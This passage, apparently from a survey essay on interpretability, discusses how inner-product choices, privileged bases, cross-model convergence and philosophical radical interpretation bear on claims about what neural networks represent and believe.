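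High-dimensional geometry mostly explains the near-orthogonality between concepts. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2. Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that the model treats concepts as independent. The test on held-out word pairs is much less open to this objection, because in a random model the difference between "king" and "queen" would not help predict the difference between "actor" and "actress".

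Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept that whitening can produce near-orthogonality and focus on the exceptions. They studied the 28 contrasts between eight European languages in three models. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions followed known relationships between languages.

Some overlaps are guaranteed because the contrasts share a language. If English, French and German had orthogonal vectors of equal length, English⇒French and French⇒German would still have a cosine of −0.5. Overlaps between contrasts with no language in common are better evidence of learned structure, though shared spellings in related languages could also contribute. Adding the directions to activations shifted the log odds for many concepts but had a limited effect on the text the models generated.

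In *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), the same three researchers and a fourth later criticized the reliance on log odds, because an intervention can leave selected log odds unchanged and still change the probabilities of unrelated words. Suppose a model gives "father" a probability of 0.6, "mother" 0.2 and "friend" 0.2. Tripling the weight of "mother" and dividing that of "father" by three gives "father" 0.2 and "mother" 0.6, and leaves "friend" at 0.2. Multiplying the weight of "mother" by nine instead gives the same odds of "mother" over "father", but lowers "friend" to 0.08.

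They also object to the common practice of adding a probe's weights to an activation, because a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, distinguish the two in the same way, by how each one transforms. If activations are multiplied by a matrix A, a steering vector must also be multiplied by A to have the same effect, while a probe must be multiplied by A⁻ᵀ to give the same readings. Converting one into the other therefore requires an inner product. With the matrix from the table, the list (1, 1) becomes (0, 1) as a steering vector and (1, 2) as a probe.

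Park, Nief and colleagues derive theirs from the model's output. They treat two activations as close if they give similar probabilities, so the inner product varies from one activation to another. A small step Δh along a probe β solves

Cov(γ | h) Δh = εβ,

where ε sets the size of the step and the covariance now weights each word by its predicted probability. They prove that a path of such steps changes the probe's reading with the least disturbance to the output distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the probe captures the concept everywhere, and the probabilities factor into a part for the concept and a part for everything else, the path also disturbs the rest as little as possible. In tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image–text model, this method preserved unrelated predictions better than adding the probe directly.

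This gives a reason for the choice that does not depend on which features the analyst hopes to find. But when a model is confident about the next word, the covariance is nearly zero in most directions and the equation may have no solution. The researchers therefore add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the result depend on the stored coordinates again. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) acknowledges a similar choice in its method. The method can transform the added matrix along with the coordinates, but this doesn't make the original matrix the correct one.

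The experiments by Park, Nief and colleagues cover only the final layer. Researchers can extend the approach to earlier layers by measuring how small changes in those layers affect the output. *FishBack* (2026) does this for GPT-2 small and finds an inner product very unlike the dot product. The difference between this inner product and the closest multiple of the dot product is about 98% of the size of the inner product itself.

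### Bases that the architecture favors

A real network does more than take dot products, and some of its operations limit which changes of coordinates are possible. One is the elementwise non-linearity, which applies the same function to each entry separately. ReLU, for example, replaces negative entries with zero and turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back returns (1, −1). So ReLU favors the basis in which the network applies it. A result that Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* implies that this holds for every such function that isn't linear. (Singh states it for the update rules used in training.)

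A basis that the architecture favors in this way is called privileged, but its directions need not be interpretable features. Shi and colleagues note that even when features have orthogonal directions, every neuron can respond to several features if those directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes.

Many models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by a multiple of its length before a layer reads it from the residual stream, the running sum of the layers' outputs. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so *ARO* (2026) explains that one can rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices that read and write it without changing the model's function. Stretching the stream unevenly, as A does, would change the lengths. RMSNorm therefore singles out the ordinary dot product without singling out a basis, which is a reason to take cosines in the residual stream more seriously than cosines elsewhere.

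Inside an attention head, there is no reason to prefer one basis for the queries and keys over another. The head compares a query vector with key vectors by dot products, which stay the same if any invertible matrix transforms the queries and its inverse transpose transforms the keys. But this change can alter the cosine similarities between keys. Yao and colleagues discuss a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to those similarities, so it could discard different words in two copies of a model that compute the same function. Some models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which reduces the freedom to choose a basis but does not remove it.

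Some individual coordinates of the residual stream stand out in practice, which is unexpected because the residual stream allows any rotation. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a model with 200 million parameters in which a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. They measured this with kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with more extreme values. The activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

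To find the cause, they switched to a normalization that treats all rotated bases alike, but the extreme values remained. Rotating a trained model barely affected its performance, which counted against rounding error as the explanation. The main remaining candidate was the Adam optimizer, whose separate step sizes for each parameter favor the basis in which the weights are stored. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the privileged basis disappeared when a small model was trained with plain gradient descent instead.

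Singh shows the same effect inside attention heads. Two transformers started out computing the same function, with weights that differed only by a rotation in each head. They stayed equivalent when trained with gradient descent but diverged at the first step with Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56%.

Adam thus gives some coordinates a special status, even though the finished network works equally well after a rotation. That status doesn't affect what the network computes, but anyone who thinks training history helps determine what a network represents has a reason to take it into account.

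### Features with more than one dimension

A feature can also occupy several dimensions. Yao and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues on models that represent the days of the week, and the months, in a circle. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees and each later day is another 51.4 degrees around. Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.62, so only the vertical coordinate distinguishes them. Moving forward a day on the circle is always the same rotation. A single line could also give each day its own position, but Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, so moving from Sunday to Monday would be a special case.

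An invertible matrix may turn the circle into an ellipse. The days still lie in a plane and keep their order around the loop, but they may no longer be evenly spaced. Changing the inner product can therefore invalidate the claim that the model represents days as equally far apart, but not the claim that it represents them cyclically.

Refusal is more disputed. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a request, while Wollschläger and colleagues describe cones that contain many such directions. Yao and colleagues observe that Arditi and colleagues used their direction in two ways. They added the vector at its original length, and they separately removed the component along it. Both interventions worked, but only the first depends on the vector's length.

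This is all compatible with linearity in a broad sense, because planes are linear objects too. Concepts such as thing⇒part are a clearer exception. The result of a linearity test can also depend on the inner product, since the usual scores measure how much of the variance a linear model explains. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives an artificial example that scores well only because one direction varies so much, and whitening reduces its score to 0.509.

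### Which conclusions depend on the choice

Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. The table applies their scheme under the assumption that probes and steering vectors change with the activations as described above.

| Conclusion | Any invertible matrix | Rotation and uniform rescaling | Rotation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given probe predicts a property | Holds | Holds | Holds |
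| Adding a difference between activations changes the output | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| A set of features spans three dimensions | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Two features are orthogonal, or have a cosine of 0.7 | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| A probe and a steering vector point the same way | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| One steering vector is twice as long as a fixed standard | May fail | May fail | Holds |
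| A sparse autoencoder has a given reconstruction error | May fail | May fail | Holds |

The first row concerns a probe that already exists. Training a new one often includes a penalty on large weights, which depends on the inner product, so two analysts using different coordinates may get different probes. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes that their reconstruction error is a Euclidean distance. Another inner product would weight errors differently and could lead to a different dictionary.

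Cosines between stored vectors may still be useful in practice. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked better when the activation differences used to build the steering vector pointed in similar directions. But *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.034) between the similarity of two inputs' difference vectors and the similarity of the steering strengths they needed. Both results could be right, because the first concerns how well a vector works overall and the second concerns differences between individual inputs.

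One could object that training produces one particular network, and that its angles are facts about it even if networks with different angles compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that such an angle is a fact about those weights and the procedure that produced them, and that a more general conclusion requires showing that the angle recurs across training runs. The objection also gives no reason to measure similarity of meaning by the dot product of the stored numbers rather than by some other inner product.

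Researchers can often test independence without choosing an inner product. If w is a probe for one concept and v is a steering vector for another, adding v changes the probe's reading by wᵀv, which is the same in any basis. To find out whether a model represents "this is dishonest" separately from "somebody would notice", an auditor could steer one and read the other at the same layer. A change of zero would show that the steering vector doesn't affect that probe, but not that later layers represent the two concepts separately, or that the probe and the vector correspond to the concepts they are named after.

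## Whether different networks converge on the same features

Yao and colleagues would draw a general conclusion from the angle between two features only if the angle recurred across training runs. Many researchers reason the same way about the features themselves. If networks trained separately from different random weights arrive at the same features, the analyst probably didn't invent those features.

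The strength of this argument depends on what else the networks have in common. Researchers may find the same features in two networks because both have learned a real division in the world, but the match may also come from shared training data, a shared architecture, or the use of the same method to study both.

Finding different features in different networks would prove less than finding the same ones. On the epistemic reading, each network has one correct explanation, but two networks that behave the same way can have different explanations, as the two adding machines do.

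### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the networks gradually recover the reality that produces them.

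Huh and colleagues compare two networks by measuring how far they agree on which inputs are similar. In each network, they find every input's k nearest neighbors, which are the k other inputs whose activations have the largest inner products with its own. The score, mutual nearest neighbors, is the average share of these neighbors that the two networks have in common. To compare a vision model with a language model, they give the vision model a picture and the language model its caption.

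Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks resembled each other more. On pictures and captions from Wikipedia, better language models also resembled vision models more. But the similarity score between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether this means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

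They expect convergence partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and partly because large networks favor simple solutions. They also prove that it happens in an idealized world, where a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. The inner product of two activations then equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the observations:

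PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))].

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either, two pictures have the same PMI as the two matching sentences. Networks trained on pictures and networks trained on sentences therefore end up with the same inner products.

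Real captions leave out much of the picture, and many different captions fit the same picture. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the proof depends on the one-to-one assumption. It also objects that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. The second objection can be answered, because a network's inner products can match a table of PMI values. But the table only records which things occur together, and calling that a model of reality requires a further argument.

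### Recalibrating the scores

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways that similarity scores get inflated. First, centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score that compares two networks' whole tables of inner products, rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs, even for unrelated activations. This makes wider networks seem more alike. Second, reporting the best match among all pairs of layers gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

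To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so they no longer belonged to the pictures, recomputed the best match, and repeated this many times. They set the new zero at τ, the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. An original score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ. With τ = 0.5, for example, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

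In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) dispute how much the surviving agreement shows. Both earlier studies used 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so an input's ten nearest neighbors made up about 1% of the collection. With so few candidates, two networks may have the same neighbor for an input because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision model might match a picture of a car with a picture of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with one about the same model of car.

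When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million pairs, the score between vision and language models for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the harder test doesn't fully explain the fall. When the neighborhood was always the nearest 1% of the collection, the agreement between vision and language models stayed steady as the collection grew. Vision and language models therefore form similar broad categories but arrange the details differently.

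The upward trend also weakened. Recent language models that outperformed older ones on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not resemble vision models any more closely, although the trend partly continued on the benchmarks Huh and colleagues had used.

Language models agree with each other much more than they do with vision models. In one test, Koepke and colleagues gave six language models long descriptions of pictures and compared how the models ranked the distances between pictures in the same category. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98. The case for convergence is therefore much stronger among language models, but they also have more in common to begin with.

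### Translating without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested convergence by translating one embedding model's vectors into another's. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, and different models' vectors are usually incompatible. They trained a translator between two models using a million texts for each, with no text in common.

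The translator is trained to produce vectors indistinguishable from the target model's real ones, to return a vector to its starting point when it is translated there and back, and to preserve the inner products between texts. This is like matching two maps of an archipelago that have no place names, which is possible only if the islands have the same distinctive layout on both maps.

The researchers translated new vectors between five text models, 8,192 at a time, for 20 pairs of source and target. Depending on the pair, the real vector closest to the translation was the correct one 82% to 100% of the time. Translation worked less well for CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, with accuracies from 0% to 72%. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1% to 100%.

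Training was fragile. The researchers kept the best of several runs, and removing any of the components they tested reduced accuracy to zero for the one pair they checked. But a failed run shows only that the translator did not find a mapping. Success is hard to explain unless the two layouts match, so the successful runs are good evidence that text embedding models share much of their geometry.

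One of the baselines shows how this kind of agreement can arise without convergence. Three of the models were built on BERT, an older language model. For any pair of these, the researchers could find the right match at least 99% of the time by comparing the raw vectors, without translation. Between models with different foundations, the same comparison did no better than chance. The BERT-based models probably use similar coordinates because they inherited them from BERT.

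### What equal outputs guarantee

Some convergence in a network's last layer is mathematically necessary. The previous section showed that multiplying every final activation by an invertible matrix, and every output vector by its inverse transpose, leaves a language model's scores unchanged. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove a converse, that if two networks give the same probabilities, one network's final activations equal the other's multiplied by an invertible matrix.

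Let f(x) be the final activation for input x and g(y) the output vector for word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)), so the log odds between two words are

log [p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))ᵀ f(x).

Suppose activations have M dimensions. Choose M pairs of words and make the differences between their output vectors the columns of a matrix L. Then Lᵀf(x) is a list of M log odds. A second network with the same probabilities has the same log odds, so Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore

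f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x).

The proof requires both matrices to be invertible, so there must be at least M+1 possible outputs, with vectors that differ in enough directions. The networks must also have the same M and give exactly the same probabilities for every input, but their architectures can otherwise differ. The theorem covers only the last layer. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more linearly similar than the three earlier layers they tested.

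This result supports the argument from convergence less than it seems to. Each final-layer activation is a linear function of the network's log odds, so an observer could work it out from the outputs alone, up to multiplication by a matrix. Agreement in the last layer therefore adds nothing to the evidence from behavior.

Separately trained networks never give exactly equal probabilities, and nearly equal probabilities may not be enough to make their activations similar. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, constructed two networks that favor the same labels but arrange them in different orders in activation space. As they increased the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18, both networks came to assign nearly all probability to their top label, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their outputs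 fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between their activations, which is 1 when the two sets are linearly related, never exceeded 0.001.

This can happen because KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely outputs. For the same picture, two networks may both assign nearly all the probability to "cat" but differ on whether "spaceship" is less likely than "chair". These tiny probabilities help determine the geometry.

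They also found a milder case in practice. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their activations was only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses. Their outputs were not especially close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this example shows only that similar performance does not guarantee similar activations. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

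*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restores the guarantee with a stricter measure of closeness. It proves that final activations are nearly linearly related if the networks give close enough scores to every output, including unlikely ones. A small KL divergence ensures this only if no probability falls below some minimum τ. Even then, the squared distance between the scores may be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 possible words, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

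In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) prove that activations in earlier layers are nearly the same across training runs, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. They assume that training determines the network's outputs and that the later layers barely stretch or shrink distances. If those layers can change small distances by a factor of up to 1+L, the possible error is proportional to √(2L + L²), where the square root is 0 when L is 0 and 0.46 when L is 0.1. The researchers acknowledge that the condition on distances is difficult to test.

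### Rotating one of the networks

Rotating a network's activations can change what every neuron responds to. In the table, network A has one neuron for color and one for shape, and network B has the same activations rotated by 45 degrees.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Red circle | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
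| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

The inner products and distances are the same in both networks, so CKA, mutual nearest neighbors and canonical correlation give their maximum scores. But no neuron in B responds to color alone or shape alone. Its first neuron distinguishes red circles from blue squares and outputs zero otherwise. Each neuron in A has a correlation of 0.71 with its counterpart in B, and pairing the neurons differently doesn't raise the correlation.

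The effect is larger in larger networks. After a random rotation of 4,096 dimensions that all vary equally, the similarity scores would still be perfect, but a neuron's correlation with its counterpart would typically be around 0.016. Its correlation with its best match among all 4,096 neurons would typically be only about 0.06.

High scores on these measures therefore show that networks share a geometry, but not that they share a basis or a dictionary. The idealized proof by Huh and colleagues has the same limit, because it determines only the inner products. Translation has it too, because a translator can learn to undo a rotation.

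Nelson and colleagues propose to remove the ambiguity in intermediate layers with independent component analysis (ICA), which finds axes along which the activations vary as independently as possible. They prove that different runs then give the same axes, except for their order and sign. If the four inputs in the table are equally common, ICA would give A's axes for both networks, because color and shape are independent. Choosing axes for sparsity would give B's axes for both, since each input then activates one neuron instead of two. Because the networks agree under either criterion, we can't use their agreement to decide which criterion to use.

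Comparing sparse dictionaries from different models raises the same problem. Researchers cannot take the cosine between directions in two separate spaces, but they can match dictionary entries that are active on the same inputs. Rotating a model's activations would not change these matches, because rotating the sparse autoencoder's dictionary in the same way gives the same loss. If the autoencoders for A and B had four entries each, both would do best with one entry for each combination of color and shape. The dictionaries would then match perfectly, even if both networks used color and shape separately in every later layer.

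A failure to match features across models would also be hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found large differences even between dictionaries trained on the same layer of one model, so two models' dictionaries could differ even if the models themselves did not.

Agreement between individual neurons is better evidence, because a rotation would destroy it. Huh and colleagues cite work by Dravid and colleagues on "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision models. Such networks apply non-linearities to each neuron separately, which favors the neuron basis and may explain why neurons match rather than arbitrary directions. It doesn't explain why the neurons respond to the same patterns.

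### Other reasons for networks to agree

Many networks learn from overlapping collections of internet data, and Koepke and colleagues think this overlap is enough reason to expect them to agree about broad categories. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that apparent agreement also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. If half the test pictures show cats and half show airplanes, almost any two competent vision models will seem to agree.

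Language models may also share a tokenizer, the procedure that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. If a tokenizer splits a name into two pieces, every model that uses it needs some way to join them. A feature that joins them could therefore appear in all of these models because they share a tokenizer.

Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia models suggests that convergence depends partly on shared origins. They applied their test for shared interpretations to both families on the name-completion task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. This fits other researchers' earlier findings that the two families use different circuits for the task. The agreement within each family could come from similar architectures and training. The low score between families is more informative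 because it shows that models can learn the same skill without converging on one mechanism.

Different networks may also converge on features that don't match human concepts. In some cases they do match. Huh and colleagues report that the distances between colors in language models resemble the distances people perceive. But if most photographs of cows show them standing on grass, many networks might learn a feature for cows on grass, and an analyst who labeled it "cow" would mislabel it in all of them. In a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what a representation is about, we may mistake spurious correlations for genuine representation.

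Even when features match human concepts, the match may result from how people chose to build the networks. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, so existing networks may be a biased sample of possible networks.

### What would support one decomposition

Finding the same discrete units in networks with different architectures, training data and tokenizers would be stronger evidence. The units would have to match one by one, without a rotation or other flexible mapping to align them. Intervening on matching units should also have matching effects, since units could be active on the same inputs but do different things.

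The comparison should also use different methods, because each has its own bias. Sparse autoencoders tend to add dictionary entries for combinations such as red squares, while methods that decompose the weights may merge parts that always work together. If both kinds of method found separate units for red and square in several unrelated networks, neither bias would easily explain the result.

Rosetta neurons meet part of this standard, since they recur in vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data. Meeting the rest would require recovering the same units with a method that does not start from neurons. Two different sets of units could still both meet the standard, for instance if one described the networks more coarsely than the other.

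## Applying radical interpretation to activations instead of behavior

Even if researchers agree about a network's units and how it computes its output from them, they still have to say what, if anything, the network believes and wants. For example, a program might bid for sealed boxes, some of which contain a gem, and always offer 6 coins for a red box and 3 for a blue one. If each bid is its estimate of the chance of finding a gem times what the gem is worth to it, at least three explanations fit the bids.

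| Explanation | Chance of a gem (red, blue) | Worth of a gem (red, blue) | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color affects only what it believes | 0.6, 0.3 | 10, 10 | 6, 3 |
| Color affects only what it wants | 0.3, 0.3 | 20, 10 | 6, 3 |
| Color affects both | 0.6, 0.15 | 10, 20 | 6, 3 |

Researchers then look inside the program and find that it multiplies two numbers to get its bid. Changing the box from red to blue halves one number and leaves the other unchanged. If one number is the chance of a gem and the other is the gem's worth, this rules out the explanation that color affects both. The bids alone could not rule it out, because they reveal only the product. But nothing in the program shows which number is which. The number that changes could be the chance or the worth, so two belief-desire pairs remain.

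Philosophers call the general problem radical interpretation: working out a system's beliefs, desires and meanings from facts that presuppose none of them.

### Davidson's speaker and Lewis's Karl

Donald Davidson posed the problem in the 1970s for an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language. Suppose a man says "es regnet" whenever it rains. What he says depends on what the words mean and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. The words could mean that it is raining, or they could mean that it is dry, if the man is wrong about the weather every time. Davidson's answer is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and, by the interpreter's own standards, mostly right. On that assumption, the words mean that it is raining.

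Davidson's interpreter works only from outward evidence. Byrne explains in *Interpretivism* that, for Davidson, what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to know about them. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has the attitudes that the best overall interpretation of it assigns. On this view, if two interpretations are equally good, no further fact makes one of them correct.

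According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson accepted that his method of radical interpretation always leaves rival interpretations of a speaker's language that no objective criterion can decide between. He thought the remaining differences were mostly harmless, like the choice between two scales for measuring the same thing.

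In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave the interpreter much more evidence. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the state of every part of his body, his physical history, and how each part would have behaved in other circumstances. The task is to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from these facts. Lewis already allowed the kind of evidence that interpretability researchers collect. He wanted to know how far the physical facts determine what Karl believes and wants, not how anyone could find this out.

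Lewis listed six constraints on a correct interpretation. Four of them involve Karl's language. The other two apply more directly to a system like the bidding program:

- Rationalization requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, what he does should have the highest expected utility of his options.
- Charity requires Karl to believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis's version makes allowances for Karl's evidence and training, so it can attribute mistakes to him that we would have made in his place.

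All three explanations of the bids satisfy Rationalization. Lewis's later work offers a way to choose between the two that remain. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, describes a simplified model in which Lewis represents a person's beliefs by probabilities P and basic desires by utilities U. When the person receives evidence e, the pair should change as follows:

⟨P, U⟩ → ⟨P(· | e), U⟩.

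Evidence changes probabilities but does not change basic desires. Suppose the bidding program opens several red boxes and finds them empty, and its color-dependent number then falls for red boxes. If that number is the probability of finding a gem, the program has learned from experience. If it is the value of a gem, the program has ignored the evidence about where gems are and has started to care less about gems from red boxes. Only the first interpretation fits the principle that evidence changes probabilities and not basic desires. The change in the number therefore helps identify the program's belief, but only together with a principle about how beliefs respond to evidence.

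### How much indeterminacy Lewis accepted

In 1974 Lewis accepted two kinds of indeterminacy. One is Quine's inscrutability of reference, which concerns the meanings of individual words. The other arises because no interpretation satisfies every constraint perfectly, and several compromises may be equally good. His example is a compulsive thief whose desires are confused.

David Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could both satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl, the person being interpreted, believes or wants. He wrote that if anyone proved the known constraints allowed this, they would have proved that some constraints were still missing.

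This is a statement of faith, and Lewis called it a "credo". He acted on it in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where he conceded that a perverse interpretation could fit the causal role of every state, because one wrong assignment can make up for another. He therefore also required the beliefs and desires to be reasonable, and his preference for natural properties is part of that requirement.

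Lewis still allowed that several interpretations could tie for best. In his 1983 postscripts to "Radical Interpretation", he wrote that Karl's attitudes are then indeterminate wherever those interpretations conflict. We can attribute to Karl either only the attitudes they agree on or, "more daringly", the attitudes from all of them.

The postscripts also extended an interpretation from Karl alone to everyone of his kind, using one scheme that assigns attitudes to physical states according to the states' usual role. Lewis compared this to mass-produced calculators in which a certain hardware state stores a number in register 17. A defective calculator in that state still has the number in its register, even if the state no longer has its usual effects.

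It is less clear what counts as a network's kind. Suppose a company trains one copy of a model further, and a direction that used to make the model refuse requests no longer does so in that copy. The direction may still represent what it did before if the copy is of the same kind as the original, but its content depends on its new role if the copy is a kind of its own. Lewis accepted that unclear boundaries between kinds are a further source of indeterminacy.

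### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to do for AI systems roughly what Lewis imagined doing for Karl. The interpreter uses a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its environment, to work out the network's propositional attitudes. These are states directed at a proposition, such as beliefs and desires.

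Chalmers argues that finding a network's concepts isn't enough. The concepts "kill" and "humans" might both be active whether the network represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

Chalmers's long-term aim is what he calls thought logging, or recording a system's attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could list every attitude, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only active or important attitudes. To avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds, he also allows "generalized" attitudes. A thermostat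 can have these if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70.

Current methods provide only parts of such a log. Researchers can train a probe to read from a network's activations whether a given square of an Othello board has a black tile. But they need a new probe for each proposition, and they have to know when the proposition is true to train it. Chalmers describes a partial solution by Feng and colleagues, who use separate probes to detect names and countries and then match each name with its country, as in "Greg lives in Italy". Goals are harder to probe for because nobody has independent labels for what a model wants.

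Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions in advance, which makes them better suited to an open-ended log. But their entries mostly correspond to concepts, and Chalmers sees no clear sign that they capture attitudes. Some entries may not even correspond to concepts. An entry that is active when a model flatters its user may mark the behavior rather than the concept of flattery, since a model can flatter people without representing flattery.

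Researchers also need a theory of content to say what any of these states represents. Chalmers divides the main theories into two groups, which are often combined. Information theories hold that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of training. Ordinary probing relies on such correlations. Use theories hold that a state represents what it leads the system to act on, which interventions test. Information theories work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use theories handle those concepts better, but Chalmers says they often leave many indeterminacies.

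### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four criteria for deciding whether something inside a language model is enough like a belief to be called one. To illustrate them, suppose a probe gives the following probabilities that a model takes each sentence to be true.

| Sentence | Probe's output | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 0.95 | True |
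| Paris is not the capital of France | 0.90 | False |
| Penguins can fly | 0.08 | False |
| Penguins cannot fly | 0.12 | True |

- Accuracy: the outputs should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know. The probe is right about both plain sentences and wrong about both negated ones.
- Coherence: the outputs should be logically consistent and should not depend on phrasing. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, but these add up to 1.85 for Paris and 0.20 for penguins, so the probe fails.
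- Uniformity: the same method should work for different subjects. The probe does equally well on cities and birds, so it passes as far as this small test goes.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation in the way it would rely on a belief. If pushing the activation along the probe's direction makes the model call the first sentence false, the probe passes for that sentence.

This probe probably detects something other than belief, such as whether the words in a sentence often occur together, which would explain all four outputs.

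Something similar happened with real probes. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were highly accurate on sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. Later probes did better. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes work by Bürger and colleagues that found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is negated. A probe trained only on sentences without negations could easily mix the two.

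Each criterion is weak alone. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "true and easy to verify online" matches "true" on almost any dataset that researchers can label. "Believed by most Westerners" can also look coherent. Unsettled questions might help distinguish a representation of accepted opinion from one of belief. Experts accept neither that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even nor that it is odd, whereas a believer's probabilities for the two should add up to 1. But a representation of the experts' *average* probability would pass this test too, because an average of coherent probabilities is coherent. It could also be accurate, work across subjects and guide what the model writes, even if the model were only reporting what experts think without believing any of it.

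All four criteria are matters of degree, so they also allow the indeterminacy of compromise that Lewis described. One direction might be more accurate while another is more coherent, and the criteria include no rule for weighing accuracy against coherence. Uniformity also depends partly on the researchers. Herrmann and Levinstein include it to ensure that a representation is useful to people, and they expect better methods to change what counts as uniform.

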